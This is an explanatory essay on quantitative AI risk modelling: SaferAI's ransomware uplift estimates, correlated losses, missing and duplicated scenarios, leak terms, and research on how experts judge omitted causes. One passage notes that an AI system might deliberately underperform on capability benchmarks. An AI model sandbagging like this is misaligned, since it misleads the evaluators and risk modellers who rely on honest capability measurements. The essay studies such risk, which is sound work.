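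The experts sometimes disagreed more about criminals than about AI. Some argued that a lack of technical skill isn't what limits the number of gangs. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a gang without a reputation may struggle to make a credible threat. Others thought newcomers could manage without joining an established operation. A better benchmark would not settle this disagreement, but with a written scenario the experts at least know which number they disagree about.

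The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group average was 0.8 for one expert but 0.08 for another. One participant gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, which suggests they may have overlooked it. In a group of nine, one such mistake can noticeably change the result.

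All this work covered only the ransomware model for small firms. For the other eight models, the modellers instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. They could compare its answers with the experts' only on the ransomware model, which both had completed. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or attempts, were up to 70% lower.

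These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied together. If the estimates for two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but the eight models without human estimates could give results far lower than experts would.

### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

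With AI at the October 2025 level, the expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in the scenario where amateurs defraud firms with deceptive messages. No single factor explained all the increases. Attacks became more numerous in some scenarios and more likely to succeed or more damaging in others.

The expected loss fell in the remaining two, ransomware against large firms and espionage by leading states. The reason given in the language model's output was that current AI tools would get in the way of highly skilled attackers. Another possible explanation is that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even when the best guess stays the same. For example, with a best guess of ten gangs, a range of 1 to 40 has a mean of 13.5, but a range of 5 to 15 has a mean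 of 10. The expected loss would fall by 26% with the same best guess.

Murray and colleagues found the same effect on individual factors in three of the other models, where increases in other factors outweighed it. The count of seven out of nine is therefore less certain than it looks, and the true number could well be higher. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions and offer the results mainly for comparisons, such as finding which stage of an attack AI helps most.

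One experiment tested whether expert review would catch bad inputs. Before sending a baseline model to a reviewer, the modellers falsified three of its twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, and more AI risk modellers should try it. But the experiment involved only one reviewer and three errors, and a deliberate falsification may be easier to notice than an honest mistake. Even if a reviewer accepts the other nine figures, they could still be wrong, because the reviewer and the modellers may share the same misconceptions.

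The capability level is also out of date. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic gave it. The best BountyBench result the modellers had was 12.5%, from a system built on OpenAI's older o3 model, and they suspected that newer models would already do better. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The modellers' second set of estimates, for an AI system that can do every task they selected from the two benchmarks, may now be the better guide. In that set, the most likely loss from ransomware against small firms is $196 million a year, and the 95th percentile is $2.9 billion.

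### When losses come together

Everything so far treats the scenarios as independent, although they often share a cause. Suppose the retailer considers two of its scenarios, the leak of customer records (a 10% chance each year) and the theft of its pricing rules (a 5% chance, at $300,000). If they are independent, both happen in the same year once in 200 years. But perhaps both exploit the same weakness in the assistant, and the pricing rules are stolen only in years when customer records leak too. Both then happen once in 20 years:

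| | Independent | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss a year | $56,000 | $56,000 |
| Chance of losing $400,000 or more | 4.3% | 7% |
| 95% VaR | $300,000 | $400,000 |

The expected loss is the same in both columns, so a firm that looks only at averages will not notice the problem. A firm that sets a reserve or buys insurance needs to know which column applies to it.

The best remedy is to put the shared cause into the model. The retailer could first draw whether the assistant has the weakness that year, then let both frequencies depend on the result. SaferAI's method allows for shared causes such as an attacker's skill, which affects several stages at once. It still leaves out some obvious links. For instance, its models don't account for the extra gangs that a higher chance of success ought to attract.

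All nine models could underestimate uplift at the same time, because their estimates all depend on benchmark scores. These scores will be too low if testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or if the system deliberately underperforms. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that, in a fuller model, this possibility would outweigh any other parameter.

Where analysts can't identify the cause, they can use a copula, a function that describes how variables move together separately from how each behaves alone. Elija Perrier explains the method for AI in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*. It rests on Sklar's theorem, which states that any joint distribution F can be split into the individual distributions F₁, …, Fₙ and a copula C:

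F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

The simulation first draws a linked set of percentiles, one for each scenario, then looks up the loss at each percentile in that scenario's own distribution. If the link is strong, a draw at the 98th percentile for leaks will tend to come with a high percentile for pricing theft. The analyst can strengthen or weaken the link without changing the individual estimates.

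The choice of copula matters most in the worst years. Under the common Gaussian copula, losses become almost independent as they grow more extreme, even if ordinary losses are correlated. A t-copula with the same correlation makes extreme losses more likely to occur together. An analyst would need records of many bad years in which several things went wrong together to choose between the two from evidence, and no firm has such records for AI. SaferAI's modellers decided against copulas for simplicity. The retailer could at least run the model once with independent scenarios and once with strongly linked ones to see how much the results depend on the link.

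A taxonomy might help analysts find such links if it sorts scenarios by cause. Two scenarios under Huwyler's Supply Chain heading may depend on the same supplier, so analysts have good reason to check whether they do. But the pricing theft and the leak could fall under IP Threat and Privacy, and analysts would have no reason to suspect from those headings that the same weakness allowed both.

### Borrowing a distribution from something similar

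The simulation also needs a loss distribution for each scenario, but a firm that has just installed an AI system has no loss data to fit one to. Perrier proposes borrowing a "lookalike" from a comparable process and describes two ways to adapt it.

The first keeps the old distribution for ordinary events and adds a small probability, ε, of something much worse. Perrier's example is a warehouse that replaces conventional picking machines with AI-driven robots. The old machines' picking times follow a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that engineers know well. The new robots follow the same curve most of the time, but occasionally they fail in a way that the old machines never did:

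F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_old(t) + ε × F_tail(t)

For the tail, Perrier suggests a heavy-tailed distribution such as the generalised Pareto, in which very large values are rare but far from impossible.

The retailer could do this with mistaken refunds. Suppose its human staff's mistakes cost $50 on average, and it expects one in 1,000 of the assistant's mistakes to come from a tail with an average of $100,000. The average mistake then costs about $150. Two-thirds of that comes from the tail, and the human records contain no information about it. The result also depends heavily on the tail's shape. If the tail follows a generalised Pareto distribution with a scale of $50,000, a shape parameter of 0.5 gives the $100,000 average. A shape parameter of 0.9 raises the tail's average to $500,000 and the cost of the average mistake to about $550. At 1 or above, both averages are infinite. Perrier leaves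 the probability and shape of extreme failures to expert judgement until data arrive, so most of the estimated loss in this example would rest on that judgement rather than on the borrowed records.

In the second approach, the analyst first assumes that the AI system behaves just like its predecessor. As observations arrive, the analyst re-estimates the curve's parameters and tests whether the curve still fits. If it doesn't, a curve with a heavier tail may fit better. This works well for frequent events. After 1,000 mistaken refunds, the retailer would know the typical cost quite precisely, but it would expect to have seen only one mistake from the tail, and there is a 37% chance that it would have seen none.

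AI can also change the route to a failure. Perrier suggests modelling this with Markov chains, in which a system moves between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure, with a probability for each move. An AI component might make minor failures less common but introduce a direct jump from normal operation to major failure. A distribution borrowed from the old system would miss that jump if the old system always gave some warning first. To find it, someone has to describe a scenario in which the new system fails without warning.

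### What SaferAI says is missing

SaferAI's modellers chose detail over breadth, so they have no figure for total risk, even for cyberattacks. The sum of the nine expected losses would cover only those nine scenarios.

They also lack a test of the estimates against real losses, apart from a rough check of the ransomware baseline. The ten gangs in the model collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all 3,000 or so people whom the modellers assume to be in the business earned at the same rate, the world total would be about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million for 2024. The two totals are reasonably close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled loss. Errors could also cancel out, since half as many attempts with twice the chance of success would give the same total. And the check covers only the baseline, so it doesn't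 test the estimates of what AI adds.

The modellers hope to test those by publishing predictions before the results of uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Agreement between their human and simulated experts can't replace this test, because both could be wrong. Data from the security companies that track attacks would also help, but attackers' methods and AI systems are changing together, so it is hard to attribute a rise in attacks to any particular level of AI.

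According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, one of the ransomware models implies that attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI systems can do all the tasks on BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. If AI reaches that level and attacks per gang stay flat, that will be evidence against the model, though not conclusive. The models leave out any improvement in defences, so the number could also stay flat because firms had used AI to fix their software first.

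## What happens to the estimate when scenarios are missing or overlap?

Suppose that the company that supplies the retailer's assistant also serves thousands of other shops and has a loss model of its own. The model contains three independent scenarios. In the first, fraudsters extract refunds from one client, and the supplier has to compensate it. In the second, someone steals one client's customer records. In the third, the assistant goes offline everywhere for several days. Nobody has thought of a fourth scenario, in which a faulty update makes the assistant refund every recent order at every client. All the figures are invented:

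| Scenario | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud at one client | 2 | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |
| Theft of one client's records | 0.5 | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Long outage | 0.02 | $20 million | $0.4 million |
| Mass refunds (missing from the model) | 0.01 | $300 million | $3 million |

With Poisson frequencies and fixed losses, an analyst can work out the distribution exactly, with and without the fourth row:

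| Result | Three scenarios | Four scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Median yearly loss | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Expected loss | $1.1 million | $4.1 million |
| 95% VaR | $2.3 million | $2.4 million |
| 99% VaR | $20.3 million | $41.2 million |
| 99.5% VaR | $21.2 million | $300.3 million |
| Expected shortfall (worst 5% of years) | $10 million | $70 million |

The gap hardly matters if the supplier sets a reserve at the 95% VaR, because the reserve is only $100,000 too small. But if it builds the expected loss into its prices, it charges about a quarter of what it should. If it buys insurance up to its 1-in-200-year loss, it buys $21 million of cover when it needs $300 million.

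Even in the complete model, the 99% VaR is $41 million, roughly the cost of two outages. Mass refunds don't affect it because they happen in 0.995% of years, just under the 1% that this measure leaves out. A board that saw only this figure would not learn that a $300 million loss was possible.

The supplier's records probably won't reveal the gap either, because there is a 90% chance of no mass refund in any ten-year period. Mass refunds account for 0.4% of events but 73% of the expected loss. A coverage test like Huwyler's would easily miss a scenario this rare, because that test could not rule out a misfit rate of 2.2%.

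### More runs of the wrong model

The supplier could not correct the estimate by running the simulation for longer, because the simulation never draws an event that has no row. Over a million simulated years, the mean of the three-scenario model would usually be within a few thousand dollars of $1.1 million, which is still $3 million too low.

Extra runs can even make the incomplete model look better to an analyst who takes stable results as a sign of quality. Over 10,000 simulated years, the mean of the three-scenario model typically varies by about $30,000 from one simulation to the next. The mean of the four-scenario model varies by about $300,000, because the mass refund might occur 90 times in one simulation and 110 times in another.

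Adding the row closes the gap, but the supplier then has to estimate a frequency for an event that has never happened. If mass refunds occur once in 200 years instead of once in 100, the expected loss is $2.6 million and the 99.5% VaR is only $42 million. Most people would find either frequency reasonable.

### One event in two rows

Leaving out a scenario makes the estimate too low, and counting the same losses under two scenarios makes it too high. Suppose the supplier's security team enters the theft of customer records under Misuse, and its lawyers enter the same thefts under Privacy. The model then has one theft a year instead of one every two years. Adding this duplicate to the original three scenarios raises the expected loss from $1.1 million to $1.6 million and the 95% VaR from $2.3 million to $3.3 million. The 99.5% VaR barely changes, from $21.2 million to $22 million, because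 the outage still causes most of the losses in the worst years.

A clerical mistake therefore makes the 95% VaR over 40% too high, whereas the missing catastrophe hardly affected it. A firm that makes both kinds of error might get the expected loss right by luck, but its exceedance curve would still be wrong.

A careful analyst might notice that the two rows tend to produce losses in the same years and link them with a copula, which can make the error from the duplicate worse. If the link is complete, every theft in the model costs $2 million and the 95% VaR rises to $4.3 million. Linking is appropriate when one cause produces two losses, but here two departments have each recorded the same loss.

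Sometimes different rows record different parts of the loss from the same event. The security team might enter $600,000 for investigating a theft, and the lawyers $400,000 for the resulting fine. The expected loss is then correct, but a model that treats the rows as independent will often put the investigation and the fine in different years, which understates how large the loss can be in a bad year.

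Giving each event one row, with separate columns for the investigation, the fine and the lost customers, solves the problem in both cases. The teams could choose the row by the first step in the event's chain. A theft that begins with prompt injection would then go under Misuse, whichever department pays for it. Only the people who build the model need to agree on this.

Overlap can also occur inside a scenario. Suppose an attacker must first deceive an employee, which works half the time, and can then try two independent routes to the customer records, each with a 40% chance. The chance of reaching the records is:

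0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32

An analyst who calculated each route from start to finish would get 20% for each and 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% for the two combined. That is too high because it gives the attacker two independent chances to deceive the employee. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* avoids this error by calculating shared steps directly instead of combining the totals for each route.

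### A row for everything else

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government study of nuclear accidents, objected that the true list of scenarios is infinite, so even a careful analysis would leave out some that the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this as a valid point about risk analysis and gave two replies.

An incomplete list of scenarios doesn't count against building reactors if the lists for the alternatives are about equally incomplete, but lists often differ in how much they miss. Suppose the retailer's listed losses come to $50,000 a year with human staff and $40,000 with the assistant. After decades of employing people, the retailer has perhaps missed losses equal to 5% of the human figure. For the new assistant, it might have missed 50% of the listed figure. The totals are then $52,500 and $60,000, which makes the assistant the more expensive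 option. Huwyler's risk delta, which counts only identified scenarios, would tend to favour whichever option the firm understood less well.

Their other reply was the extra row for "other" scenarios, which makes the list logically complete. They admitted that this looks like a trick, but argued that it replaces an emotional question with the question of what probability the row should have, which analysts can treat like any other. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in the row has happened yet. If it had, someone would have given it its own row.

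Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can turn this into a number. If a scenario happens φ times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). The analyst multiplies the initial probability of each possible frequency by that chance, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the supplier and nine similar firms have five years' experience each, 50 years in all, and the analyst starts with three equally plausible frequencies for a disaster outside the list:

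| Frequency | Initial probability | Chance of none in 50 years | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 33% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Once in 100 years | 33% | 61% | 39% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 33% | 95% | 61% |

The average frequency falls from 3.7% a year to 0.5%. Fifty years without a disaster are strong evidence against a rate of one per decade, but they do little to distinguish a rate of one in 100 years from one in 1,000. If each disaster costs $300 million, the expected loss is $3 million a year at the higher of those two rates and $300,000 at the lower. The revised figure therefore depends heavily on the probabilities the analyst started with.

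The argument is also flawed because the "other" row never contains any events, since each surprise gets its own row as soon as it happens. Suppose the supplier has added five scenarios in ten years, each after a loss that nobody had expected. If it applied Bayes' theorem mechanically, it would treat those ten years as uneventful and lower its estimate for the "other" row. But it has had a surprise every two years on average and should expect more.

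Firms that keep their old scenario lists have a better record to use. Each year, the supplier can count the losses that fitted no row in the model it was using at the time. Five such losses in ten years suggest a frequency of 0.5 a year for the "other" row. The Good–Turing estimate applies similar reasoning to a pool of incidents, and insurers make their own allowances for events missing from their models. The supplier can also record the size of each loss it counts, whereas Kaplan and Garrick's procedure gives the row a frequency but no loss. However, five past losses will probably not include the worst possible one.

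### The leak term

An "other" row covers unlisted harms, while a leak term covers unlisted causes of a harm already in the model. A leak term therefore needs a probability but no new loss estimate.

Suppose an attacker could get into the supplier's network within a year by deceiving an employee (a 10% chance) or by exploiting a software flaw (5%). If the two are independent, the chance of a break-in is:

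1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.145

A leak term of 5% for all other routes, such as a contractor's account, goes into the formula as if it were one more cause:

1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.188

The chance of a break-in has risen by about 30%, and so has the expected loss from break-ins, if the cost of each stays the same.

SaferAI's ransomware model includes no chance of success through unlisted routes. If such routes gave each attempt a further 1% chance of success, the overall chance would rise from 6.4% to 7.3%, and the expected loss would rise from $102 million to about $117 million a year.

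An omission of that size matters less when estimating how much risk AI adds, which is what the modellers care about most. If the unlisted routes are as useful to attackers with AI as without it, they raise both totals by nearly the same amount, so the difference barely changes. But AI may open routes that were not practical before. Setting the leak term to zero in both cases assumes that AI adds no risk through routes the modellers left out, and they were most likely to leave out new ones.

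### Evidence for the size of the leak

The most direct evidence comes from a count of how often the harm happens from all causes together. If industry records showed that 18.8% of similar suppliers suffered a break-in last year, and the two listed causes explained only 14.5%, the analyst could run the formula backwards:

Leak = 1 − (1 − 0.188) / (1 − 0.145) ≈ 0.05

Dams show how informative such a count can be. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, noted that about one dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled, and that engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability for new dams. If an engineer's listed causes had added up to a probability of one in 1,000, they would have accounted for less than a third of the historical rate. Unless the new dam was much safer than earlier ones, the rest would belong in the leak term.

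Firms can estimate how much their scenarios miss when AI failures are frequent. A retailer that uses an AI assistant, for example, records every refund it pays, whatever the reason, so it can compare the total with the refunds its scenarios explain. This method fails for rare harms, because nobody has an all-cause count of disasters that have happened once or never. It also measures only what the scenarios missed last year, and a new version of the assistant may fail in new ways.

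Without such a count, analysts usually have to ask experts how likely something outside the model is to happen. Psychologists have studied how well people answer this kind of question.

### Cars that won't start

In experiments reported in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), people assessed a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches, each with detailed causes, and a seventh called "all other problems". The researchers removed three of the six branches to make one pruned version and the other three to make a second.

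Each student saw one version. The instructions warned that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, including "all other problems". Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw the first pruned tree and 26 saw the second. Slovic and colleagues give the average answers, rounded here:

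| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | removed |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | removed |
| Mischief | 5% | removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| "All other", if consistent with the full tree | 8% | 47% | 61% |

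In the first pruned tree, "all other problems" had to cover the starting system, the ignition and mischief as well as everything it had covered before. Its share should have grown sixfold, but it less than doubled. Most of the probability from the removed branches went to the other branches still shown, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

The researchers repeated the study with professional car mechanics, who had an average of about 15 years' experience. Answers from the 13 who saw the full tree implied that "all other problems" should get 44% in the first pruned tree. The 16 who saw that pruned tree gave it 22%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to omissions as the students. On these figures the mechanics did somewhat better, since they gave the category half the share it should have had and the students gave it less than a third, but the groups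 are too small to show how much expertise helped.

A second study replicated the results and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged the overall chance of a car failing to start to be lower. This is a bigger problem for a loss model than the misplaced shares. If an analyst shows experts a short list of scenarios and then asks for the overall chance of a harm, the list may lower their estimate of the total as well as of the part labelled "other".

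These are tests of consistency, because the researchers compared one group's judgements with another's rather than with garage records. The people who saw the full tree may also have been wrong. The experiment doesn't provide a correction factor either. The full-tree answers implied a share for "all other problems" two to three times the one given by people who saw the shortened tree, but the researchers had removed half of the main branches. An analyst would need to know how much of an AI model's tree is missing before applying that ratio, and nobody can say how much is.

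The effect may occur because people find it hard to think of causes they can't see, because they stretch the listed branches to take in the missing causes, or because they trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations, partly by varying how credible the story behind the diagram was. They found that the first, which psychologists call availability, applied most broadly. If they are right, telling experts that a list is incomplete won't help much unless someone also helps them think of what is missing.

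### Why the wording of "other" matters

Support theory offers a general account of such results. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is:

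P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

According to the theory, breaking a description into its parts, or unpacking it, tends to increase its support. Suppose the supplier asks an expert whether its next serious loss will come from outside the listed scenarios. The listed scenarios have a support of 90 and "anything else" has 10, so the expert answers 10%. The supplier then asks about "a faulty update, a dishonest employee, a lost lawsuit or anything else". If this longer description has a support of 30, the answer rises to 30 / (30 + 90), or 25%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about the supplier.

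The way a taxonomy divides its listed scenarios can also affect how much weight people give them. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch of the tree more importance when it appeared as two branches. Huwyler's taxonomy has eight entries under Poisoning and five under Privacy, so experts who worked through it entry by entry might give poisoning more weight because it has more entries. A theft of records that appears under several headings could gain weight in the same way, even before anyone adds up the rows.

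Support theory also casts doubt on the hope of SaferAI's modellers that an expert answering a broad question will allow for routes nobody has named. It predicts that the expert will usually give a lower probability for the broad question than they would get by judging its parts separately and adding them up. Both kinds of model can therefore underestimate the risk, a detailed one because it omits routes and a broad one because the expert doesn't think of them.

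Unpacking can also make estimates less accurate, because people can give named dangers too much weight. In research that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. The average estimate was 183 for botulism, which killed about 2, and 564 for tornadoes, which killed about 99. For strokes, which killed about 209,000, it was only about 7,100. An expert who considers 20 exotic ways an AI system could fail may likewise overestimate each one, and the total could be far too high.

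The theory also has limits as a description of how people judge probability. It implies that the probabilities they give a hypothesis and its alternative will add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some sums above 100% and others below it in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. An analyst who asks separately about "a listed scenario" and "anything else" can't assume that the two answers will add up to 100%.

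Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking has less effect when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, so it makes sense to ask how many of the next 1,000 losses will fall outside the list. But omissions still had a large effect in the question about cars, which asked for a frequency ("for every 100 times").

### Asking experts about what is missing

These findings suggest that a taxonomy can help experts estimate the "other" row, but only to a limited extent. People allow for a category more easily when they can see it, so experts should go through several broad lists before they estimate what the model leaves out. Anything specific enough to have a frequency and a cost should become a new row. The remaining "other" category will be smaller, but experts will probably still underestimate it because they can't see what the lists leave out.

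The supplier could ask two groups for the estimate, using only the words "anything else" with one group and adding examples with the other. The difference between their answers would show how much the estimate depends on the wording, though neither answer is necessarily right.

Suppose the first group thinks that an unlisted loss of about $300 million will happen once in 400 years, and the second thinks once in 100 years. The supplier's expected loss is then $1.9 million using the first estimate and $4.1 million using the second, and its 99.5% VaR rises from $21 million to $300 million. Either estimate would do for setting a reserve at the 95% VaR, but the amount of insurance bought against the worst year in 200 would depend on how the question was worded.

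The supplier could instead make itself less dependent on the answer. Suppose it limits total refunds across all its clients to $5 million a day, enforces that limit outside the assistant, and would always notice a mass refund within a day. The $300 million loss then becomes a $5 million loss, and the 99.5% VaR is about $21 million at either frequency. The limit caps the daily loss from any fault or fraud that pays out money through refunds, including ones nobody has thought of. It doesn't protect against other kinds of unlisted loss, such as a lawsuit.

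## Can losses be estimated without a list of scenarios?

A refund limit protects the supplier without a complete list of scenarios, and a firm may also be able to estimate its losses without such a list. It can ask experts to estimate the total, fit a curve to past losses, or work out the most it could lose.

### Asking experts for the total

SaferAI's modellers asked their experts dozens of narrow questions about separate parts of the ransomware model. When they presented the work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter whom they address as Fabien suggested asking about the outcome instead, by describing a new AI system in detail to cybersecurity experts and asking for the "median annual risk". Fabien guessed that this would give better estimates, partly because a full description is more informative than two benchmark scores and partly because the experts could account for effects that SaferAI's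 formula omits.

These effects can be large, and some increase attacks while others reduce them. If AI doubles the chance of success in the ransomware model, the number of successful attacks rises from 128 to 256 a year. The higher profits might attract another ten gangs, raising the number to 512. Victims might then buy defences that halve the chance of success, bringing it back to 256. Fabien also mentions that attackers may run out of easy targets, that governments may step in if damage gets very high, and that firms can use AI to find flaws in their own software. An expert who gives a total can roughly account for all these effects, but nobody else can see how they did it.

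Jakub Krys, who replied for SaferAI, agreed that the fixed structure is probably the models' biggest drawback but doubted that direct questions would do better. Experts had told the team that narrower questions were easier to reason about, and the team found consensus easier to reach on them. Fabien thought consensus was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. Fabien argued that if experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the modellers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the structure themselves.

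Krys answered that experts may disagree about a total only because they are picturing different attacks, and that narrow questions get them to picture the same one. SaferAI's own paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, warns that experts who estimate narrow parts may each imagine a different mechanism, so that the combined figure does not correspond to any coherent attack. The paper adds that a broader question avoids this because everyone estimates the same outcome. Both problems are real, and which is worse depends on how precisely the modellers word their questions.

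In either case, experts can agree and still be wrong. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019), which proposes a way to combine experts' estimates, repeats an old joke about asking 1,000 people the size of the emperor's nose. Their average may have a very small standard error even if none of them knows anything about the emperor.

The dispute remains open because SaferAI hasn't compared the two methods. Krys concedes that the team may lose whatever it gains from asking narrow questions when it combines the answers. SaferAI would like to use both methods and find where its models are unrealistic by checking them against the direct estimates, but it lacks the experts' time and the money to pay them. Its one full study with human experts cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. Adding a question about the total to the next study would cost little. The modellers should ask it before the experts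 see the list of attack stages, since a list can influence people's estimates of the total.

The question would have to define "median annual risk", which could mean the loss in a median year or an expert's median estimate of the average annual loss. The choice matters because the supplier's missing scenario changed its average loss almost fourfold but barely changed its median. The experts would also need to know whose losses count and whether to include attacks that would have happened without AI.

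### Does breaking a question into parts help?

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, ran the kind of comparison that SaferAI lacks, though not on cyberattacks. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities whose true values they could look up. They randomly assigned some people to estimate each quantity directly and others to estimate parts of it, which were then multiplied together. The table gives the average error for six of the ten, as the number of times by which people were too high or too low:

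| Quantity | Asked directly | Asked in parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Six of the ten quantities were above three million, and people estimated five of those six more accurately from the parts. MacGregor and Armstrong call the typical gain roughly twentyfold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing one by the other gives a typical gain of about fourfold. The other four quantities were all about 4,000 or less, and people estimated three of them less accurately from the parts.

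Their explanation is that most people have little feel for very large numbers, and splitting a problem can replace one such number with several familiar ones. Splitting helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. In the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so multiplying the parts made the estimate worse.

The yearly damage from ransomware is a large number that few people know, so these results give some support to SaferAI's approach. But cybersecurity specialists may have a better sense of such totals than newspaper readers have of wheat totals. The parts may also be harder to estimate than they look, as some of SaferAI's experts found, and people get tired when they have to give 50 estimates.

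MacGregor and Armstrong also warn about errors that run in the same direction. If the experts put each of the nine stages in SaferAI's ransomware baseline a tenth too low, the estimated chance of success falls from 6.4% to 2.5%. If their errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the result is only about 30%. Errors in the same direction are a serious possibility with AI, because someone who underestimates what an AI system can do at one stage will probably underestimate it at every stage.

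Krys cites a textbook, *Uncertain Judgements*, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 that support asking narrower questions, but grants that they are old and may not apply to SaferAI's type of model. There is a specific reason to doubt that one of them, by Kleinmuntz and colleagues, applies. According to the University of Illinois' *Don Kleinmuntz*, Kleinmuntz's experiments had people judge an event under different background conditions and then combined the answers. This is a kind of averaging, which magnifies errors less than multiplication does.

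Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 20% chance that criminals will take an interest in it this year, and that the chance of a leak is 30% if they do and 5% if they don't:

P(leak) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10%

If the 30% should have been 36%, the answer rises to 11.2%, so an error of a fifth in one input causes an error of about an eighth in the result. In a chain of multiplied stages, the same error at any stage would change the result by a full fifth. Evidence that the first kind of splitting helps is therefore weak evidence that splitting an estimate into multiplied stages helps.

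A more recent experiment bears on Fabien's point about profit. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) splits the question of whether a person will act into how likely they think success is and the lowest chance of success at which they would still go ahead. Someone who wants to gain as much as possible acts when the first figure exceeds the second. For a ransomware gang that spends $40,000 on an attack and would collect $800,000 if it worked, the lowest worthwhile chance is 5%. An AI tool that raised the gang's chance from 3% to 8% would therefore lead it to attack when it otherwise would not. A modeller can add this effect to a scenario model.

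In April 2019, Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on 96 people, who had to predict, for example, whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. Each person gave a direct forecast, answered the two narrower questions, and then gave the direct forecast again. In about 30% of cases, the first forecast contradicted the person's own answers to the narrower questions. For instance, a participant might think an election unlikely but also think that May's chance of success was higher than the minimum she would accept. Nearly two-thirds of the participants contradicted themselves at least once, and letting them revise the forecast removed few of the contradictions.

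These contradictions suggest that a modeller who asks for both a total and its parts will often get incompatible estimates from the same expert. They don't show which answer was wrong, but asking both questions is better than asking only one, because the modeller can then ask the expert why the estimates differ.

### Forecasts of AI's total harm

Insurers already ask experts about AI when they have too few loss records. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, and the reinsurer Munich Re surveyed nearly 100 cybersecurity professionals to get expert judgement for accumulation modelling, which estimates losses when one event hits many policyholders at once (Carrier Management, 2025). The respondents rated large language models and internet-connected devices as the most immediate emerging concerns. An insurer can use a ranking like this to decide what to examine first, but not to estimate losses,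 because two people who both rank language models first might expect losses that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Other forecasters have put probabilities on the worst outcomes. One reviewer assessed a six-step argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects, by 2070. The reviewer gave each step a probability and multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.30

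The same reviewer put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by any route at 35% to 40%. The gap is a leak term of about 7% to 14% for routes outside the six steps. As Fabien hoped, the direct question brought in possibilities that the chain left out, but it didn't show whether the reviewer had allowed enough for them.

Forecasters also disagree for reasons that asking more questions may not resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute studied a collaboration between people on opposite sides of the debate about AI risk and attributed much of their disagreement to fundamental differences in worldview. An average of their forecasts would depend heavily on how many people from each side took part.

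An aggregate forecast needs no list of scenarios, but testing it requires a definition of the loss. Nobody can score a forecast for 2070 in time to use the result. Gomez and colleagues could pay their participants according to what had happened 30 days later, and a forecast of next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud could be scored almost as soon. But somebody would first have to decide which frauds count as AI-assisted, and then find out how much the victims lost.

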